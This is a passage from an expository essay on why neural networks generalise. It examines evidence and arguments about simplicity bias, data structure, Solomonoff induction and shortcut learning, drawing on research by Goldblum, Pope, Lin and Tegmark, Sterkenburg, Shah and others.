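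In a further experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether very different problems share the kind of structure that networks exploit. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, turned each row into a small greyscale image with one feature per pixel, and trained a convolutional network on the images. The arrangement of the pixels was arbitrary, so there was no local structure for convolution to exploit, but the network still predicted well. A compression bound on its error came close to the measured test error, and they conclude that a preference for low complexity explains almost all of its success.

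This conclusion is too strong. The compression method trains only 250 to 2,000 numbers here, so the trained network must have a short description. The bound proves that functions with short descriptions predict these tables well, which is evidence about the data. It doesn't show that an ordinary convolutional network would tend to learn such functions.

### Simple sequences from language models

Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether language models share the preference for low complexity. They built number sequences from short formulas that combine the position i and the number 2 using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned sequences probabilities that fell roughly exponentially as their complexity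 rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

GPT-3 had read a huge amount of human text, so its preference could come from the text, the architecture or both. To separate them, Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences of two symbols with GPT-2 before and after training. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest unit that produces the whole sequence by repetition, so 010101… has complexity 2. Among sequences of ten symbols, a million networks with random weights produced the simple ones far more often than the complex ones. For sequences of 100 symbols, the averages were:

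| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Every symbol equally likely | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest size | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium size | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest size | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between untrained networks and chance is statistically certain, but it is less than half a unit. Training accounts for nearly all of the preference in this test. The difference for untrained networks is small partly because a single deviation from a repeating pattern can raise a sequence's measured complexity from 2 to nearly 100. The table is therefore little help in judging how strongly untrained transformers favour sequences that almost repeat. The large change during training is indirect evidence about the data, because the models acquired most of their preference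 for repetition from text.

### How many dimensions images have

Another measure of simplicity is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is how many numbers we need to say where one example lies among the others. Photographs of a cup on a turntable may have thousands of pixels, but if only the angle changes, one number identifies each photograph.

Researchers can estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension from the distances between examples. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it on a line, quadruples the number on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. A point's tenth-nearest neighbour is therefore typically about 1.4 times as far away as its fifth-nearest in two dimensions, but only about 1.03 times as far in 25. The estimator averages the logarithms of such ratios over many points and takes the reciprocal of the result.

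Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied it to well-known image collections. The ranges below come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours:

| Data set | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR100 | 3,072 | 11–23 |
| CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

Pope and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They used an image generator that turns 128 random numbers into a picture to make pictures of two dog breeds, and controlled the largest dimension the pictures could have by holding some of the numbers fixed. When more of the numbers varied, networks needed more examples to reach a given test error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across, which multiplies the number of pixels by 256, made little or no difference.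 On real images, higher intrinsic dimension also generally made learning harder, with some exceptions when there were few training examples. Adding noise to CIFAR10 images in more independent directions also raised the number of examples needed.

The noise experiment shows that the absolute estimates can be much too low. Images with noise in 256 independent directions must have an intrinsic dimension of at least 256, but the estimates were only 20 to 28, compared with 13 to 21 for clean images with similar numbers of neighbours. Generated pictures with up to 64 dimensions also received almost the same estimates as those with up to 128. Other estimators gave values from 7 to 96 for CIFAR10. The ranking of data sets is therefore better supported than the claim that ImageNet has about 40 dimensions, though nearly all the estimates are far below the number of pixels.

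Low dimension alone would not be enough for successful learning. One example at each corner of a 26-dimensional cube would require 67 million examples, but ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. Networks can learn from so few only if the labels also vary in a simple way across the possible images.

### Models of hidden structure

The hidden-manifold model, which Goldt and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds this second ingredient. It generates each example in three steps:

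1. Draw a small number of random hidden coordinates.
2. Mix them with a fixed matrix into a much longer list of numbers, and apply a nonlinear function to each. This list is the input that the learner receives.
3. Compute the label from the hidden coordinates alone.

Goldt and colleagues found two features of training on MNIST that did not appear when the inputs were independent random numbers. They also found both features when they used data generated by their model.

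Mingard and colleagues, in their comparison of SGD with Bayesian sampling, cite this work among others as evidence that many of the processes people model with networks are simple. The work is limited evidence for that claim. Its model assumes a simple hidden process, and networks trained on the model's output behave somewhat as they do on MNIST, but other kinds of process might produce the same behaviour.

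Images and language also seem to be hierarchical, with edges forming parts and parts forming objects, or letters forming words and words forming sentences. The random hierarchy model of Cagnetta and colleagues (2023) isolates this property. Each class expands into a few high-level features, each of those into a few lower-level ones, and so on. Each expansion can be done in several interchangeable ways, just as one idea can be expressed in different words. The learner receives only the lowest level and has to recover the class.

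A small hierarchical target might have eight classes, eight possible symbols and three levels of rules, with each class or symbol having eight alternative expansions into two symbols. An input then has eight symbols, so there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Listing the class of each would take about 50 million bits. The rules fit into 1,152 bits, because each of the three levels has 8 × 8 expansions of two symbols, at three bits per symbol. By description length, a hierarchical target is therefore extremely simple even though its rules are random.

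Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need roughly as many examples as the number of classes times the number of alternatives raised to the power of the number of levels, which here is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Shallow networks needed a number proportional to the number of possible inputs. So a short description makes a target easy to learn only if the learner's structure can use it. Like the hidden-manifold model, this model shows what hierarchy would explain, but not how closely photographs follow such rules.

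### The statistics of natural images

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), the philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward doubt that simplicity in general explains why neural networks succeed on images. They attribute the success to specific statistical properties of images that networks are well suited to detect.

One such property is scale invariance. In the 1990s, the physicists Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. They measured how much of the variation in brightness lies in broad patches and how much in fine detail. If k is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of view, the power at k was proportional to

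1 / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19.

Doubling the frequency thus divides the power by about 3.5 at every scale, and zooming in or out leaves the statistics unchanged. The pattern held even when Ruderman reduced every pixel to black or white, with η changing only from 0.19 to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the pattern with a model in which opaque shapes, each a uniform grey, are placed at random so that some partly cover others. The brightness of two points is correlated only if they lie on the same shape. If the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a power law, so do the correlations between pixels. In real scenes too, brightness changes little within an object and jumps at its edge.

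Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found a related regularity in image datasets used for training. They ranked the principal directions of each dataset by the variance of the images along them, from largest to smallest. After roughly the first ten, the variance at rank i fell as i^(−1−α), with α at most ½. If this law held from the first direction with α = ½, the top ten of CIFAR10's 3,072 directions would contain 77% of the variance, compared with 0.3% if the pixels were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

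A Gaussian distribution with correlated pixels can have exactly the same power law as real images, and Levi and Oz's comparison included artificial data of this kind. The departure from unrelated Gaussian pixels therefore doesn't show that classification needs statistics beyond means and pairwise correlations, although Batterman and Woodward take it as a sign of this. The park photographs are better evidence for their claim, because extreme contrast values were more common in them than in a Gaussian distribution.

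Some structure doesn't show up in pairwise correlations. Suppose three pixels are black or white at random, except that the number of white ones is always even. Any two of them look independent, but together they determine the third. Batterman and Woodward, with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, looked for higher-order structure in MNIST. They turned the digits black and white, computed how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart are both white for each digit, and then did the same for three pixels. The three-pixel plots separated the digits much more clearly than the two-pixel plots.

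They judged this by comparing plots and did not measure how accurately either statistic classifies new digits. Their two-pixel measure also averages over all positions in the image, which discards information that a network can use. Pairwise statistics do help with classification, since networks early in training classify images well from low-order statistics alone.

### Simplicity or a fit to images?

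Batterman and Woodward mainly argue that no single ordering of functions from simple to complex is the right guide for every kind of data. They argue that SGD favours smooth functions with small norms, and that this works on images because brightness varies smoothly within objects. When a preference for simplicity helps, it is because it encodes facts about the domain. As evidence, they point out that networks usually predict less well than methods based on decision trees on tabular data, which lack local correlations and smooth variation.

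The argument from smoothness has a gap, and this part of it is presented as a conjecture. A photograph is smooth if its brightness changes little from pixel to pixel, while a classifier is smooth if its output changes little between similar photographs, and neither property implies the other. The linear models suggest a possible connection, because minimum-norm solutions rely on the directions in which the inputs vary most, and in natural images those are broad patches of light and dark. But this helps only if the patches also carry information about the label, and we cannot determine that from the spectrum of the images.

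Their evidence from tables is compatible with the convolutional network's success at predicting airline delays, because the two results concern different comparisons. Goldblum and colleagues show that a network designed for images does much better than guessing on tables, which suggests that images and tables share some structure. The advantage of decision trees shows that a learner with a more suitable bias does better still. A general preference for simple functions could explain the network's success, but the advantage of decision trees requires a closer match between the learner and the kind of data.

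### Whether the evidence is circular

If a data set counts as simple because a network compresses it, its simplicity cannot independently explain why the network succeeds. In the inequality for labels, the compression comes from the network's own accurate predictions, so it may be circular to say that networks predict CIFAR10 well because its labels are simple.

This objection is partly wrong. If a short program can print 50,000 labels from the images, that is a fact about the data, however someone found the program. The measurement would also have come out differently for random labels. And the inequality holds for any model that assigns probabilities to labels, including a decision tree.

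The serious problem is that the method gives only upper bounds. When a network cannot compress a set of labels, they may be complex or the network may be unsuited to them. A network that fails to learn parity, for instance, would give a bound no better than listing the outputs, despite parity's short program. Researchers who measure simplicity with networks will therefore find it mostly where networks succeed, even if simple targets on which networks fail are common. An independent test needs a measure that does not involve a network:

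| Measurement | What it describes | Independent of neural networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing labels with a trained network | Labels | No |
| Image network on tables | Labels | No, although its design did not suit the data |
| Compressing text and speech with bzip2 | Inputs | Yes |
| Intrinsic dimension from distances | Inputs | Yes |
| Power spectra | Inputs | Yes |
| Three-pixel correlations for each digit | Inputs and labels together | Yes |

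Most of the independent measurements describe inputs, whereas the claim is about target functions. Shuffling the labels of CIFAR10 leaves the spectrum and intrinsic dimension of its images unchanged but makes generalisation impossible.

The three-pixel correlations link images to labels, but only for MNIST and without a measured accuracy. The intrinsic-dimension experiments come closest to an independent explanation of why networks succeed, because Pope and colleagues limited the dimension in advance and then observed how many examples networks needed. But they varied the complexity of the inputs, not of the rule that assigns the labels.

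A direct remedy would be to compress the labels with models other than networks. Tree-based methods usually predict tabular data better than networks do, so they might give shorter codes for the same labels. Shorter codes would show that the labels are simple without relying on a network, and would suggest that the simplicity in tables is closer to the bias of decision trees than to that of networks.

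### Which data researchers have measured

All these measurements come from data that people chose to collect and, in most cases, to publish. Researchers build a labelled dataset when they expect the inputs to predict the labels, and they have little reason to share one with no pattern anyone can find. People also choose the categories in image datasets and usually assign the labels, so a dataset whose labels follow no visible pattern is unlikely to become a benchmark. Batterman and Woodward note that few of the images are ambiguous, for example between a cat and a dog, which makes the classes easier to separate.

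The selection is less severe for the statistics of unlabelled images. Ruderman reports that power laws appeared in several sets of photographs, each from a different environment, although people still chose which scenes to photograph. For labels, Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their observations hold for all data sets. To estimate how common simple targets are in the world, researchers would need a sample of prediction problems chosen without regard to whether anyone expected to solve them, and none of these studies has one.

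## Why the world might be simple, and in which language

Measurements of data can show that a target is simple, but not why. An explanation also has to say why targets are simple by a measure that suits networks. Researchers have looked for an explanation in the laws of physics, the way people build datasets, the way languages change, and a mathematical theory of ideal prediction.

### From simple laws to small networks

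A greyscale photograph with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness is one of 256^1,000,000 possible images. Defining an arbitrary function that gives each image a probability of showing a cat would take that many numbers, yet neural networks with a few million parameters classify such images well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that networks work well on only a tiny fraction of all imaginable data sets, and that the laws of physics confine the data people care about to a very similar fraction.

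Their argument starts with the process that produces an image x when the label is y. They define

H_y(x) = −ln p(x|y),

which physicists call the Hamiltonian, or energy. The less probable an image is for a given label, the higher its energy. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the label given the image is

p(y|x) = p(y) · e^(−H_y(x)) / N(x),

where N(x) makes the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1. The usual last layer of a classifier performs this calculation, so the rest of the network only has to compute the energies.

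Suppose the task is to tell two metals apart. Each input is a grid of a million atoms, each pointing up or down. In both metals neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way, but the tendency is stronger in one. If the energy depends only on the number of neighbouring pairs that point the same way, that number is all a classifier needs from the grid.

Energies in physics are often polynomials of low order, which means that each term multiplies only a few variables together. Lin and colleagues note that the order is 4 in the standard model of particle physics and between 2 and 4 in many other situations. Many interactions are also local, so only nearby variables appear in the same term, and symmetric, so the same rule holds everywhere. A polynomial of order d in n variables has up to (n + d)!/(n! d!) terms. For a square image with a million pixels, the number of coefficients for each label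 is:

| Restriction on the energy | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| None (one value for every possible image) | about 10^2,408,240 |
| Order 4 | 4 × 10²² |
| Order 2 | 500 billion |
| Order 2, with products of adjacent pixels only | 4 million |
| The same, with equal coefficients at every position | 5 |

At eight bits per coefficient, locality cuts the description of an order-2 energy from four trillion bits to 32 million, so the number of candidate functions falls from 2 to the power of four trillion to 2 to the power of 32 million. Symmetry then reduces the description to five coefficients, or 40 bits. Five coefficients can capture a simple texture but cannot distinguish cats from dogs, so a real classifier needs many more. The example only illustrates how much such restrictions reduce the number of candidate functions.

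Networks can compute these polynomials cheaply. Four hidden units with a smooth activation function σ are enough to multiply two small numbers u and v, using the combination

σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u).

Near zero, σ is approximately a parabola. Its constant and linear parts cancel in this sum, and the rest is proportional to (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. The local energy in the table contains about three million products, so at four units each it needs about 12 million units. The order-2 energy without locality needs about two trillion units.

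Lin and colleagues argue that a deep network can be more efficient than a shallow one when a process generates the data in steps. In a photograph of an animal, for example, the animal takes up a posture, light falls on it from some direction, and the camera adds noise. Lin and colleagues also prove that multiplying n numbers in a single hidden layer takes at least 2ⁿ units. For 32 numbers, that is about 4.3 billion units. A deep network can do it with 124 by multiplying the numbers in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on for five stages.

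All of this concerns which functions a small network can represent. Lin and colleagues set aside the question of how training finds those functions, which Batterman and Woodward regard as the question of real interest. An overparameterised network can also represent random labellings, so the fact that a small network can represent the true function does not explain why training finds it.

Simple laws do not guarantee learnable targets either. A computer that encrypts messages obeys simple physical laws and runs a short program, but cryptographers design ciphers so that nobody can feasibly predict the output without the key. The argument from physics explains part of the match between networks and the world. Convolutional networks have locality built in, and the argument derives locality from physical laws, independently of how well networks perform. It explains much less about why a category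 such as "cat" is a simple function of pixels.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (2025) takes the simplicity of physical laws as a basic principle of induction. On this view, we should expect the simpler of two candidate laws to be true, other things being equal, and this expectation needs no deeper justification. That may be a good account of how scientists reason, but as an explanation of why networks generalise, it restates the claim that the world is simple. It also concerns laws of nature rather than the categories in a dataset.

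### Problems that people choose

Part of the simplicity of datasets may come from the people who build them. Given a million photographs, someone could ask whether each one shows a dog, or whether the photographer had an even number of coins in their pocket. Both questions have definite answers in the same physical world, but only the first is likely to become a dataset. People also decide what to record. A medical table contains blood pressure because someone already believed it matters. People then clean the data, for instance by removing blurred images and examples on which labellers disagree.

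This process can make the targets in datasets much simpler than a typical question about the world. But it explains why those targets suit neural networks only if people and networks find similar patterns easy. Besides the insect experiments, there is some evidence that they do. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023) reports that networks, like people, benefit from regular structure when they learn a language. Researchers may also have improved the match between networks and datasets by keeping the architectures that did well on real data, as Teney and colleagues suggest.

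Selection by people cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also predict things that nobody labels. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which physics determines. But evolution selects proteins too, and tends to keep those that fold reliably, whereas a random chain of amino acids usually has no single stable shape.

### Languages that become easier to learn

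In language, the data change to suit the learners. According to the theory of iterated learning, each generation learns from what the previous one says, makes errors that favour the easier parts of the language, and passes on the result. Over time this should produce compositionality, where the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* gives the example of "cyan pentagon", a phrase most readers have never met but can easily understand.

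Suppose a language needs names for 64 objects, one for each combination of eight colours and eight shapes. If every object has an unrelated name, a child who hears 30 of the names cannot guess the other 34. If each name joins a colour word to a shape word, there are only 16 words to learn, and 30 randomly chosen objects cover all of them about 93% of the time. The child can then name objects that nobody has named before. Unrelated names are therefore likely to disappear while regular ones survive. In 2008 Simon Kirby and colleagues had people learn an artificial language from the answers of earlier participants, and the language became more structured and easier to learn.

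Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, studied iterated learning in networks without activation functions. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the network computes a linear function however many layers it has. Iterated learning still required depth. Compositional structure took several generations to emerge, after which the later generations could outperform a single network whose training stopped at the best possible moment.

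A simplified calculation suggests why depth matters. Suppose a language contains a strong pattern that many words share and a weak one that affects only a few, with strengths of 1 and 0.5. In a given time, a one-layer network that starts near zero learns about the same fraction of each. In a two-layer network, the learned strength a of a pattern with true strength s grows as

da/dt = 2a(s − a),

so strong patterns have a large head start. If each generation starts at a = 0.001 and stops at t = 5, and the next generation learns from its output, the strengths are:

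| Stage | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| After one generation | 0.96 | 0.11 | 8 |
| After two generations | 0.90 | 0.003 | 290 |

The ratio stays close to 2 with one layer, but with two layers the weak pattern has almost vanished after two generations, and the language has become simpler.

Iterated learning explains the match between learner and data without assuming it, because the learners' bias reshapes the data. But it can only change what learners pass on, such as the names of birds, and not what birds look like. Jarvis and colleagues found that iterated learning uncovers structure in the output labels but not regularity in the input features. Their networks needed an extremely large dataset to ignore input features that do not generalise.

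Some regularities of language may also have other causes. *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* (2025) looked for Zipf's law of abbreviation, the tendency of common words to be short. Participants produced material that showed this tendency, but the tendency did not develop as the material passed from person to person. Speakers' wish to save effort may be enough to explain it.

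### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Physics, selection and transmission each explain a particular kind of simplicity. A more ambitious idea is that a single measure of simplicity suits every predictable world. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed such a theory, now called Solomonoff induction.

Solomonoff's predictor predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. It gives a sequence x the probability that a universal computer, reading random bits as its program, produces output that begins with x. A 10-bit program that produces such output contributes 2⁻¹⁰ to this probability, and a 25-bit program contributes 2⁻²⁵. Suppose we have seen "01" ten times in a row, and only two programs produce output that begins this way. One is 10 bits long and prints "01" forever, and the other is 25 bits long and prints "01" ten times followed only by 1s. The shorter program gets 2¹⁵ times as much weight, so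 the predictor gives odds of 32,768 to 1 that the next symbol is 0.

Some arguments that this predictor is optimal assume that the data come from a short program, and so assume what they should explain. A better argument needs no such assumption. The predictor is equivalent to a weighted average of other predictors,

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x),

where μᵢ(x) is the probability that predictor i gives to the sequence and wᵢ is its weight. No term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i. Taking logarithms gives

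log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/μᵢ(x)) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the predictor's total loss in bits, which grows when it gives a low probability to what actually happens. If a rival has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 20 bits more than that rival, however long the sequence is. The average includes every predictor that a computer can run, so if any of them does well, Solomonoff's does nearly as well in the long run.

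The drawback is that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains this limit through an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Every predictor that a computer can run fails on some predictable sequence. One can build such a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor will never learn this sequence, although a short addition to its own code would generate it.

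Sterkenburg also questions how much the guarantee has to do with Occam's razor. The inequality holds for any positive weights, including weights that favour long programs over short ones. The predictor is universal because it gives every candidate some weight. The sizes of the weights do determine how large the extra loss can be, so favouring short programs helps in a world where short programs predict well, but the theorem does not establish that ours is such a world.

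### Simplicity in different languages

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. If B is a language in which we can write an interpreter for language A, then any program in A also works in B once we put the interpreter in front of it. So

K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction with a different constant, and neither constant depends on x. This is why many people regard Kolmogorov complexity as an objective measure.

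For small objects, the constant can matter more than anything else. An interpreter of 10,000 bits is negligible beside a program of a billion bits. But listing the outputs of a function of seven bits takes only 128 bits, so a constant of 10,000 bits lets the two languages rank all 2¹²⁸ functions in completely different orders. Sterkenburg points out that, in general, changing the language can change the complexity of any given sequence by any amount.

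Two ordinary notations for functions of seven bits illustrate this. Disjunctive normal form, the notation in Mingard's thesis, joins conditions with "or". Another standard notation joins them with "exclusive or", which is true when an odd number of the conditions are true, and does not allow "not". In this second notation, "x₁ or x₂" becomes "x₁, exclusive or x₂, exclusive or (x₁ and x₂)". The number of times that the shortest formula mentions an input bit is:

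| Function | Conditions joined with "or" | Conditions joined with "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| Is at least one bit 1? | 7 | 448 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? (parity) | 448 | 7 |

Each function is simple in one notation and very complex in the other. A learner biased toward short formulas would find parity extremely hard if it used the first notation and easy if it used the second.

We can make any function simple by choosing the language we describe it in. For a patternless function f, we can define a new language in which the program "0" computes f and every other program is an old program with a 1 in front. The shortest description of f is now one bit long, and the descriptions of all other functions have grown by only one bit.

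Sterkenburg concludes that every predictor has a simplicity bias in some language, because the outcomes it favours have short codewords in the code that its own probabilities define. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can also choose a universal computer and a limit on its running time so that the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Neural networks therefore approximate Solomonoff induction in this sense, but so would a learner that predicts badly on all real data.

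He directs this objection at Mingard and colleagues, who see a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff induction and networks with a simplicity bias. He accepts that random networks favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity and that this bias suits real data, and he finds this interesting and possibly significant. But he regards the discovery as only a starting point, because researchers still have to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

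The experiments on random networks are informative despite this objection. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with an existing compression method rather than deriving the measure from the networks' probabilities, so the relationship they found could have failed to appear. The bias toward low Lempel-Ziv complexity is therefore a real finding about networks, which a bias toward simplicity in an unspecified language would not be. Sterkenburg's argument does not undermine this finding, but it removes the guarantee that Solomonoff's theory seemed to give it.

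### Deep learning as a search for programs

Despite these difficulties, many researchers, including some at leading AI companies, think that deep learning is a practical method similar to Solomonoff induction. They hypothesise that training searches for short programs that explain the data. Here, a program is a solution that combines simple pieces that each handle only a few inputs.

The best evidence comes from working out how particular networks compute their answers, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues studied an Inception network that classifies photographs. They found a unit that responds to cars and traced its inputs to units for windows, wheels and car bodies. Those units depended on detectors for simpler shapes, and the same edge detectors helped the network recognise many objects. Programs typically reuse parts in this way, but doing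 so would be pointless in a lookup table.

Indirect evidence also comes from networks with different architectures or random starts, which often develop internal representations so similar that a linear transformation can convert one into the other. We would expect this if the networks were finding related programs, but similar training data and methods could also produce it.

Proponents of the hypothesis accept that such examples do not show that networks generally learn programs, and researchers have found equally clear mechanisms in very few large networks. The hypothesis also has two theoretical gaps. The first is that nobody has defined what it means for a network to contain a program. Programs are discrete, while parameters vary continuously, so one could gradually change a network with a certain subroutine into one without it, with no particular point marking the change. The second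 is that nobody has explained how gradient descent finds short programs, if it does. Known methods of searching through all programs take exponential time, while gradient descent uses only local information about how to lower the error.

Gradient descent does not find every short program. A pseudorandom function, such as a good cipher with a fixed key, has a short program, and a large enough network can store that program in its weights. A Bayesian learner would therefore give the function some prior probability and could eventually identify it from examples. Gradient descent would almost never find it, because a partly correct version of the program predicts no better than chance and so doesn't show how to adjust the weights. So training must favour a narrower class of programs, perhaps those it can build in steps that each reduce the error.

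This restriction makes the hypothesis more informative. The claim that networks learn short programs is open to Sterkenburg's objection until someone names the language. The restricted claim, that networks learn programs they can assemble from useful parts, specifies a kind of program and could turn out to be false. It would also connect the bias of networks with the step-by-step processes that Lin and colleagues describe, but researchers would still have to show that most real targets have programs of this kind.

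### Whether observers share a language with the world

Participants in online discussions of the hypothesis agree that it needs this further premise, and some have proposed reasons to accept it. One proposal is that observers share a language with the world because they are part of it. On this view, an observer's own construction serves as the reference computer for judging what is simple, so the world appears simple to it.

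This proposal would avoid an arbitrary choice of language, but so far it only restates the match between the language in which the world is simple and the language of those who find it simple. To explain the match, it needs a mechanism that brings the two languages together. Evolution is a plausible mechanism for brains, since animals that easily learned the important regularities of their surroundings would have had an advantage. For neural networks, researchers play the corresponding role by selecting architectures.

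Another proposal uses anthropic reasoning, which starts from the fact that observers can only find themselves in worlds where observers exist. In a world without stable regularities, memory and learning would be useless, and brains would probably not evolve. This could explain why we find some regularity around us, but not why it extends far beyond what survival requires, for example to distant galaxies. Some participants favour a stronger version, in which an observer's experience is more probable if a shorter program can produce it. We should then expect a simple world, but only because the preference for short programs is already a premise.

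A further question is why architecture and data augmentation matter if networks already have a universal simplicity bias. In the random-label study, architecture alone changed test accuracy on CIFAR10 by up to 35 percentage points.

One answer is that the additive constant in the invariance theorem matters more when there is less data. We can think of an architecture as a reference language. In a convolutional network, a function that treats every part of the image alike has a short description, because the same few weights apply everywhere. In a fully connected network, the description has to specify the weights for each position separately. Suppose this makes the description of a good classifier 20,000 bits longer. The labels of 50,000 CIFAR10 images contain at most 166,000 bits, and the extra 20,000 is about an eighth of that. The labels of 5,000 images contain at most 16,600 bits, which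 is less than the extra 20,000.

Augmentation helps in another way, by adding information that the original labels do not contain. Adding mirrored copies of the training images with the same labels tells the network that a mirrored frog is still a frog. If the constant were the whole answer, this help should become unimportant with enough data. But in the random-label study, augmentation still helped a lot on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Either a million images are too few for the constant to stop mattering, or these networks lack a universal bias and depend on what people know about images.

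## Tasks on which a preference for simplicity fails

If networks favour simple functions, they should fail when the simplest function that fits the training data is not the intended one. Networks did badly on complex Boolean targets, but in those experiments they were trained on few examples. A clearer test is to train a network on plenty of data that several rules fit, then check which rule it has learned.

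### One cut or many

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data for this purpose. Each input has 50 coordinates, and any one of them is enough to determine the label. They measure the simplicity of a coordinate by the number of cuts a classifier needs to separate the two classes along it:

- On a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut is enough.
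- On a 5-slab coordinate, the two classes alternate over five separate intervals, so a classifier needs four cuts.

In the main data set, one coordinate is linear and the other 49 are 5-slabs. To find out which coordinates a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues scramble them one group at a time. They replace a coordinate's value in each test example with its value from another random example, which breaks its connection with the label. Then they score how well the network's outputs still separate the classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

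Scrambling the linear coordinate reduced the score to between 0.49 and 0.51, while scrambling all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.00. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and so did a wide network given 249 slab coordinates. The networks were able to learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate. When one coordinate was a 5-slab and all the others were 7-slabs, the networks relied entirely on the 5-slab, so they preferred the simplest feature even when it was not linear.

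Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images, using 50,000 for training. Each image joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR10 photograph. In one class, the digit is always 0 and the photograph shows a car. In the other, the digit is always 1 and the photograph shows a truck.

| Network | Score with photographs scrambled | Score with digits scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 0.52 |
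| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All four networks learned to read the digit and made almost no use of the photograph. Yet GoogLeNet classifies 95.4% of the photographs correctly when it trains on them alone.

"Simple" is less precise here than for the slabs, because nobody has counted the cuts needed to separate photographs of cars from photographs of trucks. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that demonstrations of this kind use partly artificial data because the field lacks a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They define features for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have the bias.

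### How a less reliable feature wins

In these experiments every feature was perfectly reliable. Shah and colleagues then made the linear coordinate less reliable than the others by moving 10% of the examples into the gap between −0.1 and 0.1, where the label is random. The best single cut on that coordinate was then right only 95% of the time. The other 49 coordinates were 7-slabs, and each could be used alone to predict every label correctly.

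Six fully connected networks, each trained on 40,000 examples with the best of 180 combinations of training settings, reached test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%. Scrambling the linear coordinate reduced accuracy to about 49.8%. The same networks reached about 100% when trained on the slabs alone, so adding a simple but noisy feature lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points, even on test data from the training distribution.

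The reason is that gradient descent at first responds mainly to features that correlate with the label. In the smallest version of the problem, the labels are +1 and −1, and there are two informative coordinates. The linear coordinate equals the label. The other is a 3-slab, which is 0 for negative examples and either −1 or +1, with equal probability, for positive ones. In a network with small random weights, the first step changes the weight on each coordinate roughly in proportion to the average of the coordinate times the label. That average is 1 for the linear coordinate and 0 for the 3-slab, because the positive examples cancel one another and the negative ones contribute nothing. The first step therefore barely changes the weight on the 3-slab, even though the 3-slab determines the label completely.

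The network soon fits the training examples using the linear coordinate, and the gradient then becomes too small for it to learn anything else. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the 3-slab by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, and the weights on the 3-slab have barely moved from their random starting values.

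When the linear coordinate is noisy, about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples contradict it and continue to affect the weights. These examples could have led the networks to learn the slabs, but the networks apparently memorised most of them instead, since training accuracy rose to between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% that a single cut allows.

### Birds and their backgrounds

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under distribution shift, like the grass behind the cows in the earlier example. Researchers often study shortcuts with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the waterbirds usually appear in front of water. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs, a classifier that uses only the background correctly labels 95% of new photographs from the same collection, but only 50% when the backgrounds are random.

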